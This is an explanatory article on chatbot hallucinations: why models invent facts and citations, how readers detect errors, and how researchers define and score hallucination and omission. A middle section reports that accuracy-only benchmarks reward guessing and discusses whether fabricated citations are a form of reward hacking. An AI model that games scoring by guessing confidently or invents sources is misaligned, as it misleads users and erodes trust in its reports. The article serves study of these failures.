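# What counts as a hallucination in a chatbot answer, and how users detect and respond to it

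## How chatbots come to give false answers, and how readers' judgements are measured

A chatbot is a program that answers questions in ordinary language. Most chatbots now run on a large language model, a statistical model that developers fit to large amounts of text. The answers read fluently and are often right, but some contain false claims or cite sources that do not exist. Researchers call such content a hallucination, though they disagree about whether the word covers only false claims or also unsupported ones. Research on hallucinations covers both the models and how readers decide what to believe.

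An invented reference is the plainest example. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked three chatbots for the title of lead author Adam Kalai's dissertation. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and dated it to 2002. DeepSeek gave a different title and placed it at Harvard in 2005. Llama gave a third, at MIT in 2007. None of the titles or dates was correct, and the real dissertation dates from 2001. Any of the three answers would look plausible in a bibliography, and similar references do end up in scientific papers. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that there were 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025 alone.

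### How a model builds an answer

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to each possible next token based on the text so far. The program picks one, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. After the words "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on", the most likely continuation is a date, so the program produces one whether or not the training text contained the correct date. This process doesn't involve looking anything up. Many chatbots can also search the web, but none of the three did so for the dissertation question.

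The probabilities come from pretraining, in which developers adjust the model to predict a large body of text as well as possible. Mistakes in that text pass into the model. But pretraining pushes a model towards falsehoods even when every sentence in the training text is true, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) proved in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the same work.

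Their proof compares producing statements with sorting them. Take a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the training text and half random plausible falsehoods, and ask which are valid. Any language model can serve as the sorter: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible falsehoods. The theorem then reads:

error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − |V|/|E| − δ

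Here |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is the gap between the total probability the model assigns to statements above the cutoff and their total probability in the training text. Pretraining tends to make δ small.

The factor of two arises because a falsehood above the cutoff makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the pile, yet the model produces it with probability greater than 1/|E|. Truths below the cutoff lead to falsehoods in a different way. If δ is small, the model gives statements below the cutoff about as much total probability as the training text does. Most of that probability goes to falsehoods, because there are few true statements below the cutoff and each gets a tiny share.

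Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern that would let a model work out one person's from other people's, and for each person there are 364 wrong dates and one right one. "I don't know" would be a valid output, but a model that imitates text in which writers usually state the date will usually state one too. Kalai and colleagues derive a rule of thumb from Alan Turing's estimator, which uses the share of items seen exactly once in a sample to estimate how much remains unseen. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear there only once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely err on the capitals of countries, which appear in the text many times.

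Invented references are among the best-known hallucinations, but they fit this rule badly. Authors, publishers and other scholars all repeat the title of a published work, so few titles should appear only once. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and suggest that a neural network may store titles poorly compared with a database, but this is a conjecture and not part of the proof.

### Why guessing survives later training

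After pretraining, developers use human ratings and other feedback to turn the raw model into an assistant. This stage, called post-training, reduces hallucinations and could teach a model to answer "I don't know". But Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that the tests developers use to compare models reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Only one of the ten influential tests they examined gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit was minimal.

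The effect shows up in two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The model o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly, got 76.8% wrong and abstained on the rest. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly, got 20.8% wrong and abstained on 63.2%. o4-mini has the higher accuracy, but if each correct answer earns a point and each error loses one, it scores about −56 per hundred questions, against −5 for GPT-5-mini.

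Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses L points, a guess with probability p of being right scores p − L(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p exceeds L/(1 + L). With a penalty of three points, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. They tried this on four models that were at or near the frontier in February 2026, with and without a simple safeguard in which the model generates two answers and abstains if they disagree. When no penalty was stated, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered accuracy in all four models (from 49% to 42% for GPT-5), so a developer who ranks models by accuracy would reject it. When the scoring was stated, the safeguard improved all four models' scores. At penalties of three and nine points, every model without the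 safeguard scored below zero and would have done better by never answering.

That is good evidence that accuracy scores penalize a working safeguard, but it doesn't show how much of the guessing in a deployed chatbot comes from developers pursuing those scores. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested how the user's request affects citations, using 900 questions and twelve versions of openly available models, some raw and some post-trained. In the post-trained versions, asking for at least two citations raised the estimated share of answers with a fabricated or misused citation from 34% to 74%. Naboulsi's preregistered scoring procedure gave a smaller rise, from 32% to 57%. Asking for a long answer without mentioning sources had less effect, so length alone does not explain the increase. Asking for citations lowered the share in the raw models, but they seldom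 cited anything.

So the user in the opening example, who wants a reference, is making the kind of request that leads models to invent one, at least models of this kind. The reason is less clear. Naboulsi expected that if training had rewarded answers for looking well sourced, the increase from post-training would be steepest for real but obscure works, and it was not. Models that were simply following the instruction could produce the same figures. The study also didn't include any closed commercial models.

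Some models abstain when given the chance. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of the 2025 paper, concludes that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* describes a test in which 57 models classified made-up species names and could reply "NA" for any they did not recognise. The rate of invented answers ranged from 0.5% in the best model to 92% in the worst. This test favours abstention, though, because a model that replies "NA" to every made-up name gives up no correct answers.

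With real questions, a model that abstains to avoid errors also withholds some right answers. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that models cannot separate their right answers from their wrong ones well enough to abstain only on the wrong ones. They distinguish this ability, discrimination, from calibration. A model that attaches 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for picking out the errors. In their simulation, which assumed a level of discrimination typical of published results, a model with a 25% error rate had to withhold 52% of its right answers to bring the rate down to 5%.

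The SimpleQA figures support both camps to some extent. When instructed to guess every time, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% of the questions right and 76.7% wrong. When allowed to abstain, it gave nearly three quarters fewer wrong answers and about a quarter fewer right ones. Better incentives would therefore prevent many errors. But more than half of the answers it still gave were wrong, and these look the same on the screen as the right ones, so readers have to tell them apart themselves.

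### Doubting, checking and relying

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of experiments on chatbot users, divides a reader's response to an answer into three steps. Skepticism is recognising that the answer may be wrong or needs checking. Verification is checking it against another source, though a reader can do this and still miss the error. Reliance is letting the answer affect a decision. People sometimes doubt an answer without checking it, and the result of a check does not always settle what they do.

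Users who doubt an answer do not always check it. In an experiment summarised by Blanchard and colleagues, Liu and colleagues planted plausible misinformation in a chatbot's answers while 77 people solved quizzes, summarised articles and planned trips. One habit of those who relied on the chatbot too much was to hesitate visibly over the misinformation and then accept it. Users may also reject an answer without checking it. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude to summarise a paper and reading that poetry boosts memory by 27%. Illingworth had co-written the paper, which studied poetry workshops on environmental change and did not examine memory, and so knew at once that the figure was invented. Nothing in the summary would have shown other readers that it was false.

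Checking a reference may not settle whether it exists. The Library of Virginia's *The Case of the Phantom Article* (2023), a post about libraries and ChatGPT, describes two librarians looking for a 1970s journal article at a researcher's request. They searched the journal in print and online, the indexes, the database JSTOR, the library catalogue WorldCat, and the endnotes of the supposed author's other books. Each failed search left open the possibility that the article existed somewhere else. Retraction Watch reported a more conclusive check by another librarian, whose colleague could not find two references from a medical paper. She opened the journal issues where the articles should have been and found different articles there. She then searched for every reference in the paper's list and found that 12 of the 14 did not exist.

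A reader may check a reference, find that it is false, and still rely on the claim it was meant to support. For example, a student might discover that a cited article does not exist, delete the citation and keep the sentence.

These distinctions matter for interpreting experiments because most experiments measure only the last step, reliance. All 18 studies in Blanchard and colleagues' table examine reliance, while six examine verification and two examine skepticism. When people in a study that measures only reliance follow a chatbot less often after a change to the screen, they may have begun to check its claims or to distrust everything it produces. Either would reduce their reliance on wrong answers.

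### Hits, false alarms and d′

To tell those two outcomes apart, a researcher also has to count how many right answers the reader flags. Suppose a reader goes through 100 chatbot answers, of which 20 are wrong, and flags the ones that seem doubtful. The reader then sees a warning that the chatbot can make mistakes and goes through a comparable set of 100. The figures below are invented for illustration; the measured effects of such warnings are weak and mixed.

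| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged, of 20 | 10 | 14 |
| Right answers flagged, of 80 | 8 | 24 |
| Hit rate | 50% | 70% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 30% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.28 | 1.05 |

A hit is a wrong answer that the reader flags, and a false alarm is a right answer that the reader flags. After the warning, the reader flags four more wrong answers but also 16 more right ones, so the warning looks successful only if we count hits alone. The share of flags that are hits falls from 10 of 18 to 14 of 38.

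Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that deals with judgements of this kind, combines the two rates into one measure of discrimination:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. Half the curve lies below the middle, so z(50%) is 0, and z(10%) is −1.28. Before the warning, d′ is 0 − (−1.28) = 1.28. After it, d′ is 0.52 − (−0.52), or about 1.05.

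The formula assumes that every answer seems more or less suspicious to the reader, and that wrong answers seem more suspicious on average. Plotted by how suspicious they seem, right and wrong answers form two overlapping bell curves, and d′ is the distance between their centres. The reader flags any answer that seems more suspicious than some cutoff. Moving the cutoff raises or lowers hits and false alarms together but doesn't change d′. A reader who flags every answer catches every error but shows no ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, much like the model that is 60% confident of everything.

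The formula also shows how many of the 16 extra false alarms came from each cause. If the warning had only moved the cutoff, leaving d′ at 1.28, a hit rate of 70% would have come with a false-alarm rate of about 22%, so the reader would have flagged about 18 right answers. The reader flagged 24. About ten of the extra false alarms therefore came from greater readiness to doubt, and the other six from a poorer ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

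A single reader's d′ is imprecise. In this example the reader judges only 20 wrong answers, so the standard error is about a third of a point. A drop from 1.28 to 1.05 could easily be chance, and an experiment needs many readers to establish that such a drop is real. The measure also assumes that both bell curves have the same width. Few studies of chatbot users report d′, but one by Pak and colleagues does. They mixed hallucinated answers with correct ones in a difficult quiz and, as Blanchard and colleagues record, measured the players' sensitivity separately from their general readiness to doubt.

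## Whether a hallucination is a false claim, an unsupported one or a contradicted one

Before a researcher can count hits and false alarms, someone has to decide which answers are wrong, and that depends on what they compare the answers with. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that is given the passage "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and asked where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who works on general question answering might not, because it is true.

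Researchers judge an answer against a reference, which can be a document the user supplied, the model's training text, or the facts of the world. A reference may confirm a claim or contradict it. If it does neither, the claim is unsupported, though it may still be true. Definitions of hallucination differ over which reference to use and whether unsupported claims count.

### Departures from a source

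"Hallucination" first had a favourable meaning in computing. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, trace it to research on images, where it described programs that filled in plausible detail, for example to sharpen a low-resolution picture. Machine translation researchers later used it for translations unrelated to the original sentence, and summarisation researchers used it for statements that the original article did not support. Ji and colleagues describe one definition as standard: "generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content".

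That definition suited the programs of the time, most of which produced text from an input and so always had a source. For a summary, the source is the article; for a basketball match report, the table of scores; and for a conversation, the dialogue so far and any background text the program received.

Ji and colleagues divide hallucinations into two kinds. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source. In their example, an article reports that the US regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and the summary gives the year as 2021. An extrinsic hallucination is a statement that the source neither confirms nor contradicts. For example, an article discusses the prospects for a COVID-19 vaccine, and the summary adds that China has already started clinical trials, which the article doesn't mention.

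Neither definition depends on whether a claim is true. If the Ebola article had printed the wrong year, a summary that corrected it would contain an intrinsic hallucination. Extrinsic hallucinations are sometimes true, and Ji and colleagues note that they can add useful background, but most researchers were wary of them because nobody can check them against the source. Researchers had very little tolerance for them in summaries and more in open-ended conversation, where a program is also supposed to be engaging. Oddly, a strict reading of the definition even covers a model that reproduces a real person's email address or phone number from its training text. Ji and colleagues count this as hallucination because the input does not contain those details, although they may be accurate and the harm comes from disclosing them.

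Some researchers distinguish faithfulness, which is agreement with the supplied source, from factuality, which is agreement with facts about the world. Some earlier researchers treated the source itself as the facts, which makes the two terms mean the same thing.

In a chat, there is often no source text for the answer to be faithful to. Someone who asks for the title of a dissertation, for example, supplies only the question. Ji and colleagues had already met this problem in question-answering programs, where they found no standard definition of hallucination. Researchers in that area mostly treated world knowledge as the source. This kept the old vocabulary but changed the task of judging an answer, because an evaluator can't read through all of world knowledge as they can an article.

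### Factuality and faithfulness

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2024) revised the categories for chatbots in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, sorting hallucinations by what the answer is compared with. A factuality hallucination departs from real-world facts, while a faithfulness hallucination departs from the user's input or is inconsistent with the rest of the answer.

Factuality hallucinations include contradictions, such as the claim that Thomas Edison invented the telephone, and fabrications, which cannot be verified against established knowledge. An example of a fabrication is the claim that building the Eiffel Tower drove the "Parisian tiger" to extinction, when there is no evidence that such an animal existed.

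Faithfulness hallucinations cover a wider range of faults. In one kind, the model doesn't follow instructions. If a user asks for a Spanish translation of "What is the capital of France?" and the model replies that the capital of France is Paris, the reply is true but counts as a hallucination because the user asked for a translation. In another, the model departs from the text it was given, as when a summary puts the source of the Nile in mountain ranges instead of the Great Lakes region of central Africa, where the text puts it. In the last kind, the model's reasoning is inconsistent. For example, a model solving 2x + 3 = 11 correctly reaches 2x = 8, then divides both sides by two and gets x = 3 instead of 4.

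Ji and colleagues sort claims by how they relate to the reference, and Huang and colleagues sort them by which reference it is. The two schemes therefore cross:

| | Compared with the supplied text | Compared with the world |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicted claim | Intrinsic (Ji and colleagues); context inconsistency (Huang and colleagues) | Factual contradiction (Huang and colleagues) |
| Unsupported claim | Extrinsic (Ji and colleagues); context inconsistency (Huang and colleagues) | Factual fabrication (Huang and colleagues) |

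"Context inconsistency" appears twice because Huang and colleagues use it for both relations. They apply it to the Nile summary, which contradicts its text, and to output that describes a nurse as a woman when the text doesn't give the nurse's sex. A single claim can also fall under both columns, as the Nile summary does by misstating both its text and the facts about the river.

The scheme gives no rule for a supplied document that contains a false claim. A model summarizing the document departs from the facts if it repeats the claim and from the document if it corrects it. Both count as hallucinations unless the model attributes the claim to the document.

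Meanwhile, the older terms have changed meaning. Ji and colleagues allow an extrinsic hallucination to be true, but Yona and colleagues use the term only for statements that are false about the world. Others have defined it in relation to the training data. Readers can't interpret a published rate of "extrinsic hallucination" without knowing which meaning the researchers used.

### Training data as the reference

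The proposal to use training data comes from *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for language models. Three of the researchers had also worked on the 2022 survey. Bang and colleagues object that Huang and colleagues conflate hallucination with factual error. To judge factual error, an evaluator needs an authority outside the model, which can be hard to define and is sometimes controversial. Bang and colleagues propose to judge hallucination only against what the model had access to, which is its training data and the user's input.

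They redefine the two older terms. An intrinsic hallucination is output that is inconsistent with the input, which includes output that the input doesn't support. An extrinsic hallucination is output that is inconsistent with the training data and that the input neither supports nor refutes.

In one of their examples, a user asks a model at the end of 2024 where the most recent Summer Olympics took place. The model's training data stopped in September 2023. If it answers "Tokyo, in 2021", it is wrong, because Paris hosted the 2024 Games, but the answer agrees with its training data, so they class it as a factual error and not a hallucination. They class "Cape Town" as an extrinsic hallucination, because Cape Town has never hosted the Games. In another example, the user supplies a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars and asks where they took place according to the document. The answer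 "Paris" is an intrinsic hallucination even though the Games did take place there, because it contradicts the document.

One reason to distinguish the two faults this way is that they need different remedies. A model that abstains when uncertain hallucinates less but gains no knowledge. Access to newer documents gives it the knowledge it lacked about Paris.

The drawback of this definition is that a falsehood can stop being a hallucination once even a few people have written it down. Bang and colleagues do not count content as a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it. Huang and colleagues, by contrast, use the belief that Edison invented the light bulb as an example of a hallucination that models learn from a common misconception. Yin's audit found many thousands of invented references in published papers. If a later model trains on those papers and repeats one of the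 references, it is not hallucinating by this definition, because the reference matches its training data, but a reader still won't find the article.

Outsiders also have difficulty applying the definition directly, because they usually can't inspect a model's training data. To work around this, Bang and colleagues write questions from Wikipedia, which they assume most advanced models have trained on. They also ask about things that don't exist, such as a Hong Kong bookshop called Storyhouse, and assume that no training data describes them. These are sensible ways to test a model, but they don't help a user judge an ordinary answer, because the user knows even less about the training data than the researchers do.

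### Attempts at a single definition

Recent surveys that give general definitions of hallucination disagree about whether unsupported claims count. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) adopts the phrase "plausible yet nonfactual content", which excludes true statements even if they are unsupported. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) includes information that is "not fully grounded or verifiable". *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) defines a set of all valid question-answer pairs and treats any answer outside it as a hallucination, even if the answer is partly correct.

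Liu and colleagues take another route and leave the choice of reference open, on condition that researchers state it. Their definition has these parts:

- a reference world model W, which consists of the possible states of the world, the possible histories of the interaction, and rules for which combinations of the two can occur;
- a view V, the part of W that is relevant to an input x and that the model can draw on;
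- a conflict policy P, which settles which source prevails when sources disagree;
- the set C(y) of claims that an output y makes;
- a truth function T, which labels each claim c as true, false or unknown, given W, P and x.

An output y hallucinates with respect to W and P if and only if it makes at least one false claim, meaning a claim c in C(y) for which T(x, c) = false. Leaving something out does not count as a hallucination, because the test applies only to claims the answer makes.

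One of their examples shows how the labels work. A user writes that Freedonia lies on the east coast above New York and asks for its capital. The model has retrieved an article describing Freedonia as a fictional country from a 1933 Marx Brothers film, with no capital. It answers that the capital is Freedstadt, on the east coast, and that the population is two million. Under the policy, retrieved documents take precedence. The claims about the capital and its location are therefore labelled false, and the answer counts as a hallucination. The population claim is labelled unknown and doesn't count as one, although the model made that up too.

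Liu and colleagues count only contradicted claims as hallucinations, not unsupported ones. This is hard to reconcile with their aim of covering all earlier definitions, since the extrinsic hallucinations of the 2022 survey are unsupported by definition. A researcher can still count these as hallucinations by declaring that the source is complete. If an article is a complete account of events, then an event it doesn't mention did not happen, and a summary that reports it is false. Liu and colleagues describe the article as complete in their own example of a summary, but they don't work through an unsupported claim there.

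They also want to separate hallucinations from other failures. A program that operates a web page has hallucinated if it tries to click a "Submit" button that does not exist, but it has made a planning error if it represents the page correctly and clicks the wrong button. They also set aside errors of incentive, in which training has rewarded a model for sounding sure when it is uncertain. But the formal test can't identify these errors because it uses only the text. For a false date, the result is the same whether the model's internal information was wrong or training had rewarded a guess. The test is more useful for making researchers state their assumptions explicitly, since a claim that some technique "reduces hallucinations by 40%" means little without them.

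### Whether confidence matters

Other researchers define a hallucination by how the model expresses an error. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) argue that a hallucination is a confident incorrect answer, meaning one that doesn't explicitly express uncertainty. Earlier definitions often required an error to be plausible. Kim and colleagues reply that nearly everything a current model writes is fluent and plausible, so the requirement excludes almost nothing. A confident error is also more dangerous than a hedged one, because it gives the reader no cue to check.

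Researchers have not followed this principle in practice. Kim and colleagues examined the 91 text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, and found that 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 of the first authors. Twenty-three agreed that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said their own work did.

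Their formal rule depends on asking a question many times. Researchers take a question with a known answer and put it to the model in its original form, in paraphrases that add no hints, with different instructions and with different settings for how the program picks each word. If the original answer is correct, there is no hallucination. Otherwise the question gets one of three labels:

- semantic illusion, if the model answers correctly under at least one condition;
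- expressed uncertainty, if it never answers correctly but expresses uncertainty under at least one condition;
- confabulation, if it gives a wrong answer without expressing uncertainty under every condition.

Only semantic illusions and confabulations count as hallucinations. Kim and colleagues applied this definition to two fairly small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. When all the instructions simply asked for an answer, 62% of the questions the models got wrong were classed as semantic illusions, 36% as confabulations and 2% as expressed uncertainty. When the researchers added an instruction inviting the model to reply "I don't know" if uncertain, confabulations fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%.

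The hallucinated share of the errors therefore fell from 98% to 68%, which could happen without any change in the original answers. Under this rule, a question leaves the count if the model expresses doubt under any of the conditions, even if its original answer was flatly false. Read literally, the rule also labels an original "I don't know" a semantic illusion if some paraphrase brings out the right answer. Kim and colleagues present the labels as diagnostics, and they are useful for finding out what a model can be made to retrieve, but they are a poor description of what a user saw on the screen.

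Yona and colleagues treat an appropriately hedged error as a hypothesis, not a hallucination. They consider a hedge appropriate if the doubt it expresses matches the model's own uncertainty, measured by how likely the model is to give a conflicting answer if asked again. Adding "I might be mistaken" to every answer does not meet this standard, because the hedge stays the same while the model's uncertainty varies. If a model would give the same wrong answer every time and states it confidently, its wording is honest but it still hallucinates. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and expect that only better knowledge will remove them.

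One objection to the definition is that a hedge does not correct the error. A librarian who receives a hedged reference to a nonexistent article still has to search for it. In the definition's favor, the hedge gives the reader a reason to search before using the reference, though experiments are needed to show whether readers do. Liu and colleagues add that expressing uncertainty better can remove a false claim without making the model more capable. A program that omits the "Submit" button from its internal picture of a page may report that it is unsure how to proceed, but it still fails to submit the form.

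### Five cases

Applying the definitions to the same five cases makes their differences easier to see. In two cases, a user supplies an article about Ebola and asks for a summary. One summary adds that the virus is named after a river, which is true but not in the article. In the other case, the article wrongly dates the approval of the first vaccine to 2016, and the summary repeats the date. The other three cases have no supplied document: the outdated answer about the Tokyo Olympics, one of the invented dissertation titles that chatbots attributed to Adam Kalai, and the step from 2x = 8 to x = 3. None of the answers contains a hedge, even when the question is reworded. Few of the works discuss all five cases, so several of the verdicts below are inferences from the wording of the definitions.

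| Definition | Reference | True but absent from the article | False and copied from the article | Outdated fact | Invented citation | Arithmetic slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | The source, or world knowledge if there is none | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Arguably |
| Huang and colleagues | Facts, the user's input and the answer itself | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bang and colleagues | The user's input and the training data | Yes | No | No | Yes | Arguably |
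| Liu and colleagues, version A | The article, not assumed complete | No | No | No article | No article | No article |
| Liu and colleagues, version B | Current facts | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kim and colleagues | An answer key, here current facts | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yona and colleagues | Current facts | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Set aside |

The choice of reference explains most of the disagreement. The copied date is a hallucination when checked against the facts but not when checked against the article. The two versions of Liu and colleagues' definition differ only in their reference, yet they lead to opposite classifications. The outdated answer about Tokyo counts as a hallucination under every definition except Bang and colleagues', because their reference ends in September 2023, along with the model's training data.

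The river's name is true, so it isn't a hallucination under definitions that use current facts. It is one under most definitions that use the article, because the article doesn't support it. Version A also uses the article but doesn't count the name as a hallucination, because it classes unsupported claims as "unknown" and counts only false ones. That disagreement would remain even if everyone chose the same reference. Terminology differs too, since the sentence is an extrinsic hallucination for Ji and colleagues and an intrinsic one for Bang and colleagues.

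The sources differ on whether they cover errors like the arithmetic slip. Huang and colleagues list it by name, while Yona and colleagues leave reasoning errors out of their discussion. "Arguably" appears in the table because x = 3 contradicts the equation in the user's question, which could make it unfaithful to the input, though neither Ji and colleagues nor Bang and colleagues discuss such a case.

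Only the invented citation counts as a hallucination under every definition that applies to it, so it is a safe example for an experiment. Other materials need more care. A reader who checks a summary against the article can notice that the article doesn't mention the river and still miss the false date, because the article contains the same mistake. An experiment that uses the article as its reference would record no error for that reader.

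### Objections to the word

Ji and colleagues defend the term "hallucination" by analogy with psychology, where it means a perception that feels real but has no external cause. Hallucinated text likewise seems to be based on real information, and readers can't easily tell it from text that is.

The Scientific American opinion article *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* rejects the comparison. When Macbeth sees a dagger in the air, his eyesight, which usually represents the world well, has failed. A language model has no such faculty to fail. It predicts plausible text in the same way whether or not the text is true. The article warns that talk of hallucination encourages people to misunderstand the technology, attribute human qualities to it, and blame the program for mistakes that are the responsibility of its makers or users. It proposes "bullshit" instead, in the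 philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true.

The word "bullshit" can also be criticised for attributing human qualities to chatbots. Fisher (2024) points out that indifference to truth sounds like a state of mind, and that a bullshitter has to be a speaker. Wind in the trees may sound like "shhh", but it isn't telling anyone to be quiet. Fisher therefore proposes a definition that doesn't require a mind, under which a model bullshits if it responds to a factual question with a statement it has not first assessed for truth. Whether a chatbot bullshits then depends on how its developers have built it. In October 2023, ChatGPT gave Fisher a detailed story about the former British prime minister John Major falling into a pond. In November, it answered the same prompt by saying there was no record of such an incident. Fisher thought the program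 seemed to have begun checking its output, though two conversations are weak evidence for that.

*ChatGPT is not bullshit*, another opinion piece, published in Times Higher Education, goes further and argues that people who use the label "bullshit" misunderstand both the technology and Frankfurt, whose concern was moral.

The larger problem for anyone counting errors is that "bullshit" also covers true statements, as the Scientific American article accepts. If one of the chatbots had happened to give the right dissertation title, the answer would still have been bullshit in this sense, because the word describes how a model produces its text. A word like "hallucination" is still needed to separate wrong answers from right ones.

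"Confabulation" comes closer to a suitable replacement. Clinicians use it for false accounts that patients give to fill gaps in memory, without intending to deceive. The term doesn't suggest perception, but it still compares a program with a human patient. Kim and colleagues find it too narrow because it implies that the knowledge is missing. In their test, 62% of the errors concerned questions that the model answered correctly under some other condition. They compare these errors to people's answers to a well-known trick question. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people say "two", although they know that it was Noah's ark. Kim and colleagues therefore keep "hallucination" as the general term and reserve "confabulation" for errors that persist under every condition.

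Another candidate is "fabrication", which about 40% of the researchers in a survey cited by Kim and colleagues preferred. It suits an invented citation but fits the Tokyo answer poorly, because that answer was once correct and nobody made it up. Liu and colleagues think it is unrealistic to ban or replace "hallucination" now that the word is established.

Intent matters only in this debate over words. Lying requires an intention to deceive, confabulation excludes one, and Frankfurt's original account of bullshit includes an intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is doing. None of the definitions in the five-case table mentions intent, so researchers can count hallucinations without deciding whether a model has intentions. Confidence does affect the count, because Kim and colleagues and Yona and colleagues make it a condition. Liu and colleagues' definition excludes vague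 hedges such as "likely true" but covers checkable statements such as "70% likely". The other definitions make no exception for hedged errors. If a chatbot gives an invented reference and adds, with good reason, that the reference may not exist, the answer contains a hallucination under Huang and colleagues' definition but not under Yona and colleagues'.

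## Whether leaving out relevant information counts, and how both faults are scored

The five cases above all concern something the answer states, but an answer can also fail by leaving something out. Suppose a patient tells a doctor about a penicillin allergy, and the program that writes up the consultation leaves it out of the note. Every sentence in the note may be true, yet a colleague who relies on it could prescribe the wrong drug. This fault is an omission, the absence of information that the question or task required. Researchers disagree about whether omissions are a kind of hallucination. They also need a different method to count them, because checking the answer's sentences doesn't reveal what is missing.

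### Taxonomies with and without omissions

*HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) divides hallucinations into 11 types, one of which is "information omission". It applies when a task calls for a complete and accurate rendering of the supplied text and the output leaves out some of the details. In the paper's example, a user asks for corrections to a misspelt sentence about a dog that barked loudly at its foe, and the model returns "The dog barked loudly", which contains nothing false but omits the foe. The paper links this type to "undertranslation", a term from machine translation research.

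Whether added information counts as a fault also depends on the task. If the user asks only for spelling corrections and the model also adds that the foe was a squirrel on a nearby branch, Xu and colleagues call the squirrel "baseless information". They don't apply that label to tasks that ask for new information.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Dawn After the Dark*, extend the idea to questions without a source text. Their "incompleteness hallucination" occurs when a model answers a question about a set of facts and leaves some of them out. A model asked for ten book titles on social cognitive theory gave only eight. Li and colleagues could find no trace of one of them, *Cognitive Foundations of Social Behavior*, so the list was both too short and partly made up.

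Other definitions do not cover missing content. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) defines hallucination as incorrect, contradictory or fabricated content that a model produces. Liu and colleagues' definition also excludes omissions. The collections of labelled errors that researchers use to train and test detectors tend to leave omissions out too. *Mycelium* (2026), a comparison of such collections, lists the error categories of RAGTruth, ANAH, FRANK, FAVA-Bench and TofuEval, none of which is for missing information.

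One good practical reason to count omissions is that if a score covers only false claims, a developer can improve it by making answers shorter. A translation that drops a sentence also misrepresents the original, much like one that adds a sentence. But a single combined rate would not show which fault had changed, and the two often need different remedies. For example, telling a program to stick to the transcript of a medical visit may stop it from inventing a symptom but not from leaving out an allergy.

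Medical researchers usually report hallucinations and omissions separately. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, a study of programs that write hospital discharge instructions, defines hallucination as added clinical information that the reference text neither contains nor implies. It defines omission as the absence of important information that the reference text contains and that safe care requires. Separate reporting addresses the worry about short answers as well as a wider definition would, and it keeps the meaning of "hallucination rate" narrower.

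### Omission in terms of logic

When an answer has a source text, omission is nearly the reverse of hallucination. Kees van Deemter's *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination* (2024), which deals with programs that turn data into text, proposes a logic-based synthesis of existing classifications of both. An account of this kind is based on entailment, where one text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. The output contains something extra or wrong if the source doesn't entail it, and leaves something out if it doesn't entail the source.

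The sentence about the dog shows how this works. The source is "The dog barked loudly at its foe."

| Output | Does the source entail the output? | Does the output entail the source? | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dog barked loudly at its foe. | Yes | Yes | None |
| The dog barked loudly at its foe, a squirrel. | No | Yes | Addition |
| The dog barked loudly. | Yes | No | Omission |
| The dog barked at a squirrel. | No | No | Both |

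Van Deemter acknowledges that all current thinking about hallucination, including the logical approach, has limitations. One is visible in the table. "The dog was silent" would fall in the last row with the squirrel example, although only the dog sentence contradicts the source, so a researcher needs a further test for contradiction. The logical test would also find no omissions in an output that contradicts itself, because in standard logic a contradiction entails every statement.

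The larger problem is that every summary fails the second test, because a summary is supposed to leave things out. Open questions are even harder, because if the source is all world knowledge, every answer omits nearly all of it. Entailment can show that something is missing, but not that it belonged in the answer.

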